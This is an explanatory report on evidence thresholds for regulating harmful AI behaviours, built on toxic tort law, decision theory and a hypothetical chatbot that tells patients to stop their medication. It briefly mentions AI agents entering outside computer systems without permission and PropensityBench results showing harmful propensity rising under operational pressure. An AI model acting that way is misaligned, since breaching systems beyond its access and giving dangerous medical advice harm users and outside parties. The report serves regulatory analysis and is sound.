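# How Much Evidence Should Trigger Regulatory Action Against a Harmful AI Behavior

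## The decision a regulator faces and the terms it turns on

Regulators of artificial intelligence, like regulators of drugs, chemicals and cars, have to decide when the evidence against a product is strong enough to act on. With AI, the concern is usually a behavior, such as giving dangerous medical advice, deceiving users, or entering outside computer systems without permission, as AI agents did in 2026. An evidence threshold is the amount of proof an authority needs before it may take a given step, from opening an inquiry to taking the model off the market. Other fields of law have long had such thresholds, and much of the vocabulary comes from toxic tort law, the part of American injury law that covers claims that a substance made someone ill.

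Regulators seldom have complete evidence. Suppose a regulator hears that a chatbot encourages people to stop taking prescribed medication. Testers have run 200 conversations in which a simulated patient complains of side effects, and in eight of them the chatbot told the patient to stop taking the medication. Hospitals have reported five patients who stopped their drugs after talking to it. A university team has begun comparing users with non-users but will have no results for two years. The regulator has to decide whether to do anything before then.

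Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that AI regulators persistently lack information, and that by the time anyone properly understands what a system does in the world, it may be too late to intervene effectively. If they are right, waiting for the university team by default is a bad policy. But that doesn't mean the regulator should pull the chatbot tomorrow because of eight conversations.

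### Four questions in one

"Is there enough evidence?" sounds like a single question, but it contains four:

1. What does somebody have to show? It could be that the model gives the bad advice in tests, or that its advice puts people in hospital, or that it put one particular patient there.
2. How convincingly?
3. Who has to show it: the regulator, the developer, or the injured person?
4. For which action?

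People often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered them all. For example, "Developers should have to prove their models safe" says who carries the burden of proof, but not what counts as safe, how sure anyone must be, or what happens to a developer who fails.

For toxic tort cases, the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* (2005), a proposed draft of an influential summary of American injury law, separates general causation (the substance can cause the disease) from specific causation (it caused this plaintiff's disease). A patient suing for damages must show both, while a regulator deciding about a product sold to millions mostly needs to show general causation.

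In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a dispute about overtime pay, the U.S. Supreme Court treated who must prove a claim and how convincingly they must prove it as separate questions. The law already required the employer to prove that its sales staff fell under an exemption. The staff wanted the employer to meet a higher standard of proof, partly because employers control much of the evidence. The justices unanimously refused and applied the ordinary civil standard.

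The choice of action matters at least as much. Schachtman Law's *Relative Risk of Two in Medical Malpractice Cases* (2014) quotes Judge Jack Weinstein on Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces used in Vietnam. Weinstein held that an agency may restrict or prohibit a toxic substance by rulemaking "despite a very low probability of any causal relationship", whereas a court needs a probability above 50 percent to award damages. The same studies could therefore be enough to support a ban but not to award damages to any veteran.

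### What a regulator can do

The mildest step is an information request, in which the regulator asks the chatbot's developer for its test results, complaint records and logs. A compelled evaluation goes further by requiring the developer to run tests that the regulator specifies, or to let outside testers run them, but like an information request it does not change the product.

A public warning tells people about the suspected danger but leaves the product on sale. The developer can lose customers as a result, and the regulator cannot easily take the warning back. A required fix makes the developer change the model or the software around it, for instance by adding a filter that catches advice about stopping medication. A restriction bars some uses or some users, so the chatbot might stay available for everything except medical conversations, or only to adults. Withdrawal removes the chatbot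 entirely, including from any clinic or company that has built a service on it.

This order is only rough. A public warning could ruin a small developer that a narrow fix would barely have affected. Full withdrawal is hardly possible for an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, because people keep the copies they already have.

Unlike the other steps, information requests and compelled evaluations also produce evidence. Requiring strong proof before a regulator could ask for test results would be close to circular, since the proof may exist only in those results. This is a reason to set a low threshold for these steps, but not for withdrawal.

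### How convinced the decision-maker must be

The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. One of the lowest standards in American law is "reason to believe". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, can issue a formal complaint on that basis, as it did against several major oil companies in the dispute that led to the U.S. Supreme Court's *FTC v. Standard Oil Co. of California* (1980). A complaint only starts the case. To win at a full trial, the Commission's lawyers must prove their claim by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely true than false. The standard therefore depends on the action the agency wants to take, even when the facts are the same.

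A state must meet the next standard above preponderance, "clear and convincing evidence", before it can end a parent's rights over a child. Criminal convictions require the highest standard, proof "beyond a reasonable doubt". Clermont observed in *Procedure's Magical Number Three* that the law has settled on these three standards for deciding cases, although in theory there could be one for every degree of belief. Continental European courts formally apply a single standard in both civil and criminal cases, which is that the judge must be convinced the facts are true.

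What do the phrases mean in numbers? Between 2007 and 2012 researchers put that question to 124 American judges, nearly all from state trial courts. *Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) gives the average answers:

- reasonable suspicion, which lets police briefly stop someone: 42.1 percent
- probable cause, which lets them arrest or search: 49.7 percent
- preponderance of the evidence: 54.4 percent
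- clear and convincing evidence: 73.4 percent
- beyond a reasonable doubt: 90.1 percent

The averages rise in the expected order, but the spread around them matters more for a regulator. The standard deviation was 5.4 points for preponderance, 16.6 for probable cause and 22.5 for reasonable suspicion. An official deciding whether to open an inquiry would apply something like the two lowest standards, and the judges agreed much less on those than on the three standards that decide cases. So if a statute lets an authority act on "reason to believe" without defining the phrase, two officials with the same file on the chatbot could reasonably make different decisions. The exact percentages deserve little weight, because the judges were a convenience sample from training conferences and none was answering as a regulator. One appeals judge called the attempt to quantify these standards "a search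 for fool's gold", and whether anyone should try is a long-running dispute.

Preponderance is the default in American civil cases because it lets the two sides "share the risk of error in roughly equal fashion", as the U.S. Supreme Court put it in the overtime case. Courts require stronger proof when a statute or the Constitution demands it, and occasionally when the government takes unusually coercive action against an individual, such as stripping someone of citizenship. An order to withdraw a commercial chatbot is coercive, but it does not look much like taking away a person's citizenship. If Congress passed an AI law that did not specify a standard of proof, an American court would probably apply preponderance.

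### Who has to do the convincing

"Burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for an issue to be considered. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

The dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) was close to a controlled experiment on the burden of persuasion. The parents of Brian Schaffer, a boy with learning disabilities, challenged a Maryland school district's education plan for him. An administrative law judge heard three days of evidence, found the case close, put the burden on the parents, and ruled for the district. A federal court then held that the burden belonged to the district. The same administrative law judge reconsidered, found the evidence in "equipoise", and ruled for the parents.

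The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents, under the usual rule that the party seeking relief must prove its case. Under that rule, a regulator that wants a chatbot withdrawn would have to prove its case. Where a law requires approval before release, the burden would ordinarily fall on the developer, because the developer is asking for approval.

The family's best argument was that schools know far more than parents do, and that nobody should have to prove facts that only the other side holds. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that schools had a "natural advantage" in information but pointed out that Congress had instead addressed this by letting parents inspect the school's records and get an independent evaluation, at public expense if they disagreed with the school's own. An AI law could likewise require the developer to produce logs and test results while leaving the burden of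 persuasion on the regulator.

The majority also remarked that very few cases end in an exact tie. But the party that bears the burden of persuasion also loses when there is hardly any evidence on either side. That could be the normal situation with a new AI behavior, so the burden could matter more often than the rarity of ties suggests.

### Propensity, exposure and relative risk

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is what it tends to do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) counts a model as capable of something if it would usually succeed when it tried. A model may be able to instruct someone in building a bioweapon and still refrain from doing so. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that an assessor needs to know a system's propensity to use a dangerous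 capability in order to judge how likely that capability is to cause harm. Any chatbot that can write a sentence is capable of telling a patient to stop taking medication, so the regulator wants to know how often it does.

In this report, propensity is the rate at which a model behaves in a given harmful way under stated conditions. *PropensityBench* (2025) shows why the conditions must be stated. Under standard tests, OpenAI's o3 model had a harmful propensity of 2.2 percent and its o4-mini 7.8 percent. When the researchers put models with low scores like these under operational pressure, the rates rose to as much as 59.3 percent. Likewise, the eight bad answers in 200 conversations are a rate of 4 percent for one type of simulated patient, and the rate might be very different for a more insistent one.

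The remaining terms concern harm to people. Exposure is contact with the suspected cause. The National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) defines the dose of a chemical as the amount that has entered the body, which depends on the size and duration of the exposure. For a chatbot, exposure is use, and the nearest thing to a dose might be the number of conversations or the hours spent in them. The background rate is how often the harm occurs without the exposure. For example, many people stop taking their medication without using a chatbot.

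Suppose the university team finishes its study and finds this:

| Patients on prescribed medication | Number | Admitted to hospital after stopping it |
|---|---|---|
| Used the chatbot (exposed) | 10,000 | 30 |
| Did not use it (unexposed) | 10,000 | 10 |

The background rate is 10 per 10,000. Relative risk (RR) is the rate among the exposed divided by the rate among the unexposed, here 30/10 = 3. The attributable fraction is the share of harm among the exposed that exceeds the background rate:

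(RR − 1)/RR = (3 − 1)/3 = 2/3

The background rate would predict 10 of the 30 admissions among users, so the other 20 are the excess.

Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011) warn in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for American judges, that "attributable" does not necessarily mean "caused by". People with bad side effects may be more likely both to consult a chatbot and to quit their drugs. If so, the relative risk could be 3 even if the chatbot were harmless. If the link is causal and the users are otherwise alike, two thirds is also the probability of causation, which is the chance that the chatbot caused any one user's admission. Many courts look for a relative risk above 2 because this chance is then more than one half.

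Relative risk also doesn't measure the scale of the harm. At the rates in the table, a million exposed patients would have 2,000 extra admissions. If the rates were 3 and 1 per million, the relative risk would still be 3, but there would be only two extra admissions. A regulator has to take that difference into account, although a court deciding one patient's claim can mostly ignore it.

A test result also doesn't give a relative risk, because the 4 percent is a rate per conversation and the figures in the table are rates per person. A propensity of 4 percent may add almost nothing to hospital admissions if nearly every patient ignores the bad advice. A propensity of 0.1 percent still means 10,000 bad answers over ten million such conversations.

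### Why toxic torts, and where the comparison strains

A leg broken in a car crash can be traced to the crash without statistics, but the cause of a disease is often harder to find. The American Law Institute explains that the known causes of a disease may account for only a fraction of cases, and that the role of a substance often shows up only when researchers compare groups. Many suspected AI harms are hard to trace for the same reasons. The five hospital patients had other reasons to stop their drugs, and examining any one of them could not reveal a tripled risk. The maker also tends to hold the best evidence, such as a drug company's trial data or an AI developer's logs. In both fields, people may have to decide before the research exists, because good group studies are slow and expensive.

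Unlike chemicals such as benzene, AI models change quickly. A developer can retrain a chatbot or rewrite its standing instructions within weeks, so by the time the university team's study appears, it may describe a product that nobody uses any more. Someone then has to show whether the old finding applies to the new version, which again raises the question of who bears the burden of proof.

The other difference, which mostly helps the regulator, is that models can be rerun and leave logs. Researchers cannot knowingly expose people to a substance they suspect is harmful, so, as Green and colleagues note, they usually have to observe exposures that happened anyway and consider how the groups differed. Testers can ask a chatbot the same question a thousand times, change one detail, and repeat the test without endangering a patient. Logs may also record exactly what the chatbot told each of the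 five people in hospital, whereas an expert in a chemical case may have to estimate a dose from decades earlier. These advantages depend on the developer having kept the old version of the model and its logs. Even then, the logs and reruns can show that the chatbot told a man to stop taking his tablets, but not whether he would have stopped anyway.

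## How the costs of error set the amount of evidence needed

A regulator that is unsure whether a chatbot puts patients in hospital can make two mistakes. It can raise a false alarm by acting against a harmless behavior, or miss a harm by failing to act against a harmful one. Demanding more evidence makes false alarms rarer and missed harms more common, so the right amount of evidence depends on how bad each mistake would be.

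### The basic rule

Suppose the regulator has to choose today between one particular action and doing nothing. Call the probability that the behavior is harmful p. Acting is a mistake only if the behavior is harmless, so the expected cost of acting (the cost of the mistake times the chance of making it) is (1 − p) × C(false alarm). The expected cost of doing nothing is p × C(missed harm). Acting is the better bet when

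p × C(missed harm) > (1 − p) × C(false alarm)

which rearranges to

p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed harm)]

Medical researchers developed this rule for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) count it among the most important advances in medical decision-making. But they admit that doctors seldom use it, partly because its thresholds tend to look implausibly far from the ones doctors act on.

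The amount of evidence needed depends only on the ratio of the two costs. In *Burden of Proof*, an economic analysis of how much evidence courts and agencies should require, Kaplow (2012) points out that high stakes alone are therefore no reason to demand more proof, because they make both wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals worse.

Here is the rule applied to three steps a regulator could take against the chatbot. The costs are illustrative, and each row has its own unit.

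| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a missed harm | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information request | 1 | 99 | 1/100 = 1% |
| Required fix | 1 | 4 | 1/5 = 20% |
| Withdrawal | 1 | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |

An unnecessary request for test results wastes some of the developer's staff time, whereas failing to ask could leave a dangerous behavior undiscovered. An unnecessary filter takes engineering work and blocks some useful answers. An unnecessary withdrawal takes the chatbot away from everyone it was helping, which could plausibly be as bad as leaving a harmful one on sale. A regulator that puts the probability of harm at 30 percent should therefore demand the test results and require the filter, but leave the chatbot on the market.

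*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) applies the same reasoning to AI regulation and concludes that whether the evidence justifies intervening depends on the specific intervention.

The 50 percent threshold for withdrawal matches the preponderance standard, but only because the two costs in that row are equal. Kaplow argues that when an authority regulates future conduct, the costs would be equal only by coincidence, and the right threshold could be very high or very low. For example, an examiner should be much surer that a driver is safe before licensing them to carry hazardous substances than before licensing them to drive a car.

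A threshold below 50 percent also means acting against behaviors that are probably harmless. *Causality and the Interpretation of Epidemiologic Evidence* gives an example to which few people would object: an authority may ban an unimportant food additive on weak evidence, without concluding that it causes disease.

The rule gives a probability, and the regulator still has to get there from a file of evidence. The link is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the behavior is harmful than if it is harmless. In Kaivanto's model, evidence is strong enough when its likelihood ratio exceeds

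[(1 − p₀)/p₀] × [C(false alarm)/C(missed harm)]

where p₀ is the probability of harm before the evidence came in. If the regulator starts at 10 percent, the first bracket is 9. Withdrawal then needs evidence that is nine times likelier if the chatbot is harmful, and the fix needs evidence that is 2.25 times likelier. The information request needs only 0.09, so the regulator could ask for test results even if its first evidence pointed toward the chatbot being harmless. A regulator that started at 1 percent would need evidence 11 times as strong for each step. Two officials can therefore agree about the costs and the evidence and still disagree about what to do, because they began with different suspicions.

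### Hill's "differential standards"

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped to show that smoking causes lung cancer, reached a similar view without a formula. Hill, in *The Environment and Disease*, a lecture he gave in London in January 1965, set out nine viewpoints for judging whether an association is causal, and these made the lecture famous. At the end he turned to what people should do with such a judgment. As a matter of science, he held, the evidence should stand on its merits regardless of what hangs on the verdict. But people in occupational medicine usually want to take action, and that almost inevitably leads to "differential standards before we convict". He gave three examples:

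- On "relatively slight evidence", we might restrict a drug for morning sickness in pregnant women. If we are wrong, the woman and the drug industry will survive.
- On "fair evidence", we might replace a probably carcinogenic oil in a workplace with a non-carcinogenic one, since a mistake would do little injustice.
- We would need "very strong evidence" before making people burn a fuel at home that they dislike, or give up the cigarettes, fats and sugar that they like.

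Hill added that requiring very strong evidence does not mean answering every critic before acting. He said that all scientific work is incomplete, but that this does not entitle anyone to ignore what is already known or to postpone action that seems necessary in light of it.

Hill's stated reasons all concern the consequences of a false alarm. The historian David Rosner (2015) instead emphasizes missed harm. He thinks Hill was undoubtedly referring to thalidomide, a drug that had caused severe birth defects a few years earlier, and reads Hill's first example as a case where the chance may be slight but the risk is great. Both considerations reduce the amount of evidence needed to justify action.

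The smoking example fits the formula less well. According to Hill's lecture, doctors who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at a rate of 2.27 per 1,000 a year, against 0.07 among non-smokers. The risk of missing a harm that large should lower the threshold, unless overriding people's choices is also very harmful. Hill probably thought it was, since he wrote of making people stop.

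Phillips and Goodman (2004), in *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill*, complain that epidemiologists turned Hill's nine viewpoints into a checklist and forgot the ending of his paper. They read the ending to mean that an authority should act whenever the expected benefits exceed the expected costs, even without statistical proof, and should take very costly actions only when it is sufficiently certain of a substantial benefit. They concede that this reading is generous, because Hill never mentioned decision theory. They also think he chose his first example, restricting a drug for morning sickness, badly, because he dismissed what pregnant women might want and simply asserted that no great harm was at stake. The morning-sickness drug Bendectin was later withdrawn and then rehabilitated.

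Phillips and Goodman criticize the habit of waiting for statistical significance. By convention, researchers call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time. That cut-off ignores how much harm either mistake would do, and Phillips and Goodman point out that keeping the status quo while waiting is also a decision.

For example, suppose the university team releases early figures on 2,000 chatbot users and 2,000 non-users, with six hospital admissions among the users and two among the others. If the chatbot made no difference, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 29 percent of the time, so the result is far from statistically significant. But this split is 2.8 times as likely if the chatbot triples the risk than if it has no effect. If those are the only two possibilities and the groups are otherwise alike, a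 regulator that initially saw a 10 percent chance that the chatbot triples the risk should now see a 24 percent chance. That is high enough to justify requiring the fix, but not withdrawing the chatbot.

Phillips and Goodman are just as critical of the opposite default. They argue that precautionary principles typically call for restrictions until somebody has "proven" that there is no harm, which is still a decision based on ignorance. (Kaivanto shows that weaker versions, limited to cost-effective measures, are compatible with weighing the costs of error.) Phillips and Goodman would rather let policymakers ban an easily replaced chemical when the honest estimate is a 50-50 chance that it is hazardous. Researchers and companies would then gain nothing by manipulating the data to make the hazard look slightly more or less certain. That is true if the threshold for banning the chemical is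 far from 50 percent, but any threshold creates the same temptation for estimates near it. If the threshold is 20 percent, a developer whose chatbot has an estimate of 21 percent has a good reason to get it down to 19.

### When a better study is worth the wait

Besides acting now or never, the regulator can often wait for better evidence, an option this section has left out so far. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) gave doctors two thresholds, with treatment withheld below the lower one, given above the upper one, and a test ordered in between. Kaivanto's model of AI regulation similarly has a red light, a green light, and an amber zone for waiting and monitoring.

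More evidence is useful only if it could change the decision. A National Academies Press volume describes a patient whose probability of disease would be 98 percent after an abnormal exercise test and 76 percent after a normal one. If the doctor would treat at 76 percent anyway, there is little point in running the test.

To see when it is worth waiting for more evidence, suppose that the required fix costs $1 million and that the chatbot, if harmful, does $250,000 of harm a month. The developer will replace the model after 16 months, so the total harm without the fix would be $4 million. The regulator thinks the chatbot has a 30 percent chance of being harmful. A three-month study would cost $100,000 and give the right answer 90 percent of the time, whether or not the chatbot is harmful.

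| Choice | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 0.3 × $4 million | $1,200,000 |
| Require the fix now | 0.7 × $1 million | $700,000 |
| Wait for the study and follow it | See below | $492,500 |

Waiting has three costs. The study costs $100,000. If the chatbot is harmless, there is a 10 percent chance of an unnecessary $1 million fix, which adds an expected cost of 0.7 × 0.1 × $1 million = $70,000. If it is harmful, patients suffer $750,000 of harm during the study, and there is a 10 percent chance that the study misses the problem and they suffer the remaining $3.25 million of harm. That adds an expected cost of 0.3 × ($750,000 + 0.1 × $3.25 million) = $322,500.

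So the regulator should wait, even though 30 percent is above the 20 percent threshold for a fix. The basic rule applies when a regulator has to decide now. But the two-year university study would come too late.

The speed at which the harm grows strongly affects how sure the regulator can be that a behavior is harmful and still prefer to wait. *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds* (Kohn, 2009) gives formulas for the two limits when no harm occurs during the test. The first row below uses these formulas, and the other two rows add the harm done during the test, keeping the eventual total at $4 million.

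| Harm during the three-month study | Wait if the probability of harm is |
|---|---|
| None | 5% to 62% |
| $250,000 every month | 7% to 41% |
| $250,000 in the first month, doubling monthly | 9% to 28% |

In the last row, a regulator at 30 percent should require the fix immediately.

Kolt and colleagues argue that harm from AI may often fit this last row. They say that where systems are closely connected, the harm from delay tends to multiply, while the harm from acting early tends to grow only linearly. They compare this to a pandemic, in which closing borders works best before anyone knows much about the disease and may achieve little later. So the case for intervening can get weaker as the evidence gets stronger. They suggest, for example, that a regulator might tighten safety standards based on interim results from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

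The argument depends on its assumption about how harm spreads. It seems strong for an AI agent that breaks into other computer systems, because each breach can open the way to more. It is weaker for bad medical advice, which harms patients one at a time, so the total harm grows roughly with the number of users. But many companies may build products on the same model, and one flaw could reach all of their customers. Kolt and colleagues treat the degree of connection as central and leave the thresholds for particular settings to future work.

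Irreversible harm also favors acting early. Kaivanto draws on an old result in economics about wilderness land. Because people can develop the land later but cannot undo the development, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. An open-weight release is also permanent, so a regulator should need less evidence to delay one than to shut down a chatbot that the developer could switch back on. But a shutdown can also be irreversible if it bankrupts a small developer.

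A temporary measure can avoid much of this dilemma. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation (2026)* lists three responses to insufficient evidence: get more of it, narrow the permitted use, or decline to rely on the system. The regulator could combine the first two by blocking conversations about medication for three months while the study runs.

*CENTRY (2026)*, a statistical model for monitoring AI risk, gives a worked example in which the system drops a doubtful data source once the estimated probability of elevated risk passes a baseline. Above 90 percent, the system also needs two approved sources to agree before it gives a confident answer. These changes are justified before anyone knows whether the original answer was wrong, partly because operators can reverse them. The 90 percent figure is only illustrative, and a reversible step with little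 downside should usually have a much lower threshold.

### Objections to the rule

**The costs are disputed.** There is no agreed value for a hospital admission, let alone for losing access to a useful chatbot, and Kaivanto concedes that interest groups will fight over every number in the model. Djulbegovic and colleagues allow for such disagreement by adding a weight for how much the decision-maker minds one kind of harm compared with the other. For the required fix, an official who counts false alarms double gets a threshold of 2/6, or 33 percent, instead of 20 percent. One who counts missed harms double gets 1/9, or 11 percent. If the probability of harm is 50 percent, both officials would require the fix. They would disagree only if the probability were between 11 and 33 percent.

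A regulator that won't put numbers on how bad each kind of error is still weighs them against each other when it decides how much evidence to require. If it requires 95 percent certainty that a behavior is harmful before acting, it is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a missed harm, whether or not it would defend that ratio in public.

Kaivanto thinks the difficulty is worse for general-purpose models, because they have so many uses that nobody can list all the harms a mistake could cause. This is a serious problem when deciding whether to withdraw a whole model, but much less serious when deciding whether to filter one kind of medical advice, where a mistake would mostly harm people who ask about medication.

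**A tiny probability of vast harm can dominate the calculation.** If a behavior might lead to a catastrophe a billion times worse than a false alarm, the threshold falls to about one in a billion, and almost any suspicion is enough to justify action. One common answer is to ignore risks below some fixed probability. Kaivanto objects that a probability means little without the costs attached to it, and would let the cut-off vary with those costs. He also excludes infinite costs, which people in effect assign to values they refuse to trade off. That helps when two camps each treat their own concern this way, but it doesn't solve the original problem, because a cost a billion times larger is still finite.

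A better reply is to compare the available actions. A one-in-a-million suspicion of catastrophe may well justify asking for test results. It justifies withdrawal only if withdrawing now is better than asking first, and the results will often substantially raise or lower the probability. This reply works only if there is time to ask, so the objection still largely holds for a catastrophe that could happen within days.

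**Forgone benefits are easy to leave out when setting a threshold.** Phillips and Goodman cite phenylpropanolamine, a popular decongestant that regulators banned on weak evidence and, in their view, without regard to the cost to consumers. To avoid this omission, regulators should count all four outcomes (acting or not acting, when the harm is real or not), including what an action costs when it is correct. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* gives a medical example in which an undetected disease costs 95, a treated one costs 15, an unnecessary intervention costs 5, and leaving a healthy person alone costs nothing. Intervening when the disease is present therefore saves 80, and the probability of disease that justifies intervening is 5/(5 + 80), or 5.9 percent. Ignoring the cost of treatment would put it at 5 percent.

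The correction can be much larger for a withdrawal. Suppose half of the gain from removing a harmful chatbot disappears because users also lose its good advice or switch to another chatbot that is nearly as bad. The threshold then rises from 50 percent to 1/(1 + 0.5), or 67 percent. Kaplow would also count the chilling effect on other developers, who may abandon useful products after seeing a harmless one punished.

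Firms need thresholds they can predict. A developer cannot plan if the regulator re-estimates the costs of error in every case, and a regulator under pressure could adjust the estimates to reach the answer it wanted. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) argues that companies should set limits on acceptable risk in advance, because otherwise they will be tempted to decide afterward that whatever risk they found was acceptable. The same reasoning applies to regulators.

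Koessler and colleagues also describe how several limits can trigger different measures. British nuclear regulators treat the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. These are limits on the risk itself, while an evidence threshold sets how sure the regulator must be that a behavior is harmful. The same layered design would work for both. An AI regulator could announce that it will request information when the probability that a behavior is harmful reaches 1 percent, require fixes at 20 percent and order withdrawals at 50 percent.

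Koessler and colleagues do not want such limits to decide cases automatically, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and firms would have an incentive to produce low ones. Kolt and colleagues see advantages in open-ended standards that do not specify what information should trigger action. A regulator could accommodate both views by publishing a schedule of the probability it requires for each action, leaving open what kinds of evidence can establish that probability, and giving reasons whenever it departs from the schedule. It would need separate schedules for mild and severe harms, since a 20 percent threshold for requiring a fix makes sense only when missing the harm would be about four times as bad as a false alarm.

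## Showing that something can cause a harm: general causation in toxic tort law

Developers could learn from a published schedule of probabilities how sure a regulator has to be before it acts, but not what evidence could make it that sure. American courts have faced a version of this problem since the mid-1970s, when large numbers of people began suing over asbestos. A plaintiff who relies on studies of groups must establish general causation, meaning that the substance can cause the disease. Agencies ask a similar question when they assess chemicals, a step they call hazard identification. *Reference Guide on Toxicology* (Eaton, Goldstein and Henifin, 2025) describes it as roughly equivalent to general causation.

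### From exposure to cause

The plaintiff has to show exposure to the substance, and often the amount. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025) describes a man with mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos, who blamed fibers that his father had brought home on his work clothes. Two experts supported him, but neither knew how much asbestos his father had been exposed to at work, so the man lost without a trial. In a case about a chatbot, logs could provide most of the evidence of exposure.

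The next step is to show an association, meaning that the exposed group has more of the disease than the unexposed group. Any real increase is enough for general causation, although many courts look for a doubling when deciding what caused one person's illness. Green and colleagues then ask whether some limitation of the study could have produced the association and, after allowing for that, how plausible a causal explanation is. Their 2011 chapter is from the third edition of a handbook for judges. The *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, Fourth Edition* (Kagan, Kaye and colleagues, 2025) replaced that edition in December 2025, but courts still follow the same steps.

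A study can mislead in three main ways. The first is chance. If the chatbot made no difference, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as the university study's 30 admissions to 10 only about 0.2 percent of the time.

Bias is a systematic error in how researchers select or measure people. For example, hospital staff who have read about the chatbot might ask about it whenever a patient has stopped taking tablets, but not otherwise.

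Confounding means that some other difference between the groups explains the result. Suppose the university team sorts its patients by how bad their side effects were:

| Side effects | Users | Users admitted | Non-users | Non-users admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 4,000 | 28 (0.7%) | 1,000 | 7 (0.7%) |
| Mild or none | 6,000 | 2 (0.03%) | 9,000 | 3 (0.03%) |
| All | 10,000 | 30 (0.3%) | 10,000 | 10 (0.1%) |

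Among patients with similar side effects, users and non-users have the same risk. The relative risk of 3 arises only because users were four times as likely to have severe side effects. A larger study would not have corrected this imbalance.

If the association survives these checks, somebody still has to judge whether it is causal. Experts usually turn to the nine viewpoints from Hill's 1965 lecture, which translate to the chatbot fairly easily:

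| Viewpoint | Question about the chatbot |
|---|---|
| Strength | How much higher is the users' risk? |
| Consistency | Do other teams find the same thing elsewhere? |
| Specificity | Is the excess confined to people who asked about medication? |
| Temporality | Did patients use the chatbot before they stopped their drugs? |
| Gradient | Do heavier users have a higher risk? |
| Plausibility | Is it believable that patients would follow the advice? |
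| Coherence | Does the finding fit other facts, such as pharmacy records? |
| Experiment | Do admissions fall when the developer blocks the advice? |
| Analogy | Has similar advice from websites done similar harm? |

Temporality is the only one of Hill's viewpoints that is indispensable, since a cause cannot come after its effect. A substance does not have to reach a set score on the others. The American Law Institute says in section 28, comment c, of its draft Restatement that no algorithm exists for applying the viewpoints. They have no ranking, some suit one case better than another, and several require judgment about the amount and value of other evidence. Reasonable scientists can therefore disagree about the same data, including whether a study that found no effect clears the substance or is inconclusive.

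The American Law Institute adds that the consequences of error can influence scientists' judgments about causation. A scientist may call a substance toxic despite uncertain evidence because missing a real danger would be much worse than losing the product. A regulator that bases its threshold on the consequences of error, as described earlier, could therefore count the severity of a missed harm twice, once in its experts' cautious judgment and again in its own low threshold. It should ask the experts how likely the harm is and decide for itself how to respond.

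### Bendectin and the judge as gatekeeper

Much of this law comes from lawsuits by families who claimed that Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug, had caused birth defects. Until the early 1980s, courts generally accepted a qualified expert's opinion as enough evidence of causation, and the plaintiffs had substantial success at first. But the litigation prompted new research, which tended to clear the drug. By the time the dispute reached the U.S. Supreme Court, the manufacturer's expert had reviewed more than 30 published studies covering over 130,000 patients, none of which had found that Bendectin causes malformations.

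Judges looked for a way to keep the remaining cases from juries. In *Brock v. Merrell Dow* (1989), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court applying Texas law, ruled that a Bendectin plaintiff could not win without statistically significant epidemiological evidence, whatever other evidence there was.

The American Law Institute calls this the high point of courts' overreliance on scientific thresholds. It argues that how much evidence permits a reasonable inference is a legal question, and that even scientists do not apply a mechanical test. Most courts have since declined to require epidemiological studies in every case, partly because such studies are sometimes impossible. But they give other evidence much less weight when many epidemiological studies tend to show that the substance does not cause the harm.

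This makes it important to distinguish strong evidence of safety from a study that was too small to find anything. Suppose a team compares 1,000 chatbot users with 1,000 non-users, and the chatbot triples a 1 in 1,000 risk of admission. The team would expect about three admissions among users and one among non-users, and would find a statistically significant excess among users only about 4 percent of the time. A developer that presented the likely finding of "no significant difference" as proof of safety would be relying on a study that had little chance of detecting the harm.

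The Supreme Court took up Bendectin in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The plaintiffs' experts relied on animal studies, comparisons of chemical structure and new analyses of existing human studies. The trial judge had excluded their testimony because scientists did not generally accept these as ways to establish causation. The justices rejected general acceptance as the only test, but they made trial judges "gatekeepers" who must decide whether an expert's method is reliable. They suggested asking:

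- whether anyone can test the method, or has done so
- whether other scientists have reviewed it
- how often it gives wrong answers
- whether standards control its use
- whether the field accepts it

Chief Justice Rehnquist objected that the new test would require judges to become "amateur scientists". When the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, the court applied the test and again excluded the Bendectin families' experts, because they had done their research solely for the litigation, had not submitted it for peer review and had not adequately explained their methods.

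In *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court let judges review experts' conclusions as well as their methods. Robert Joiner had lung cancer and blamed industrial chemicals called PCBs. His experts cited a study in which infant mice developed a different cancer, along with four studies of people. Two of the four found no significant link, one did not mention PCBs, and the subjects of the last had also been exposed to other carcinogens. The Court found too large an "analytical gap" between the studies and the experts' conclusion, and held that the trial judge could exclude their testimony.

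An expert who relied only on the chatbot's 4 percent rate in tests to conclude that it causes hospital admissions would leave the same kind of gap. Evidence that patients often follow the advice would help close it, much as evidence of a shared biological mechanism can connect animal results to people.

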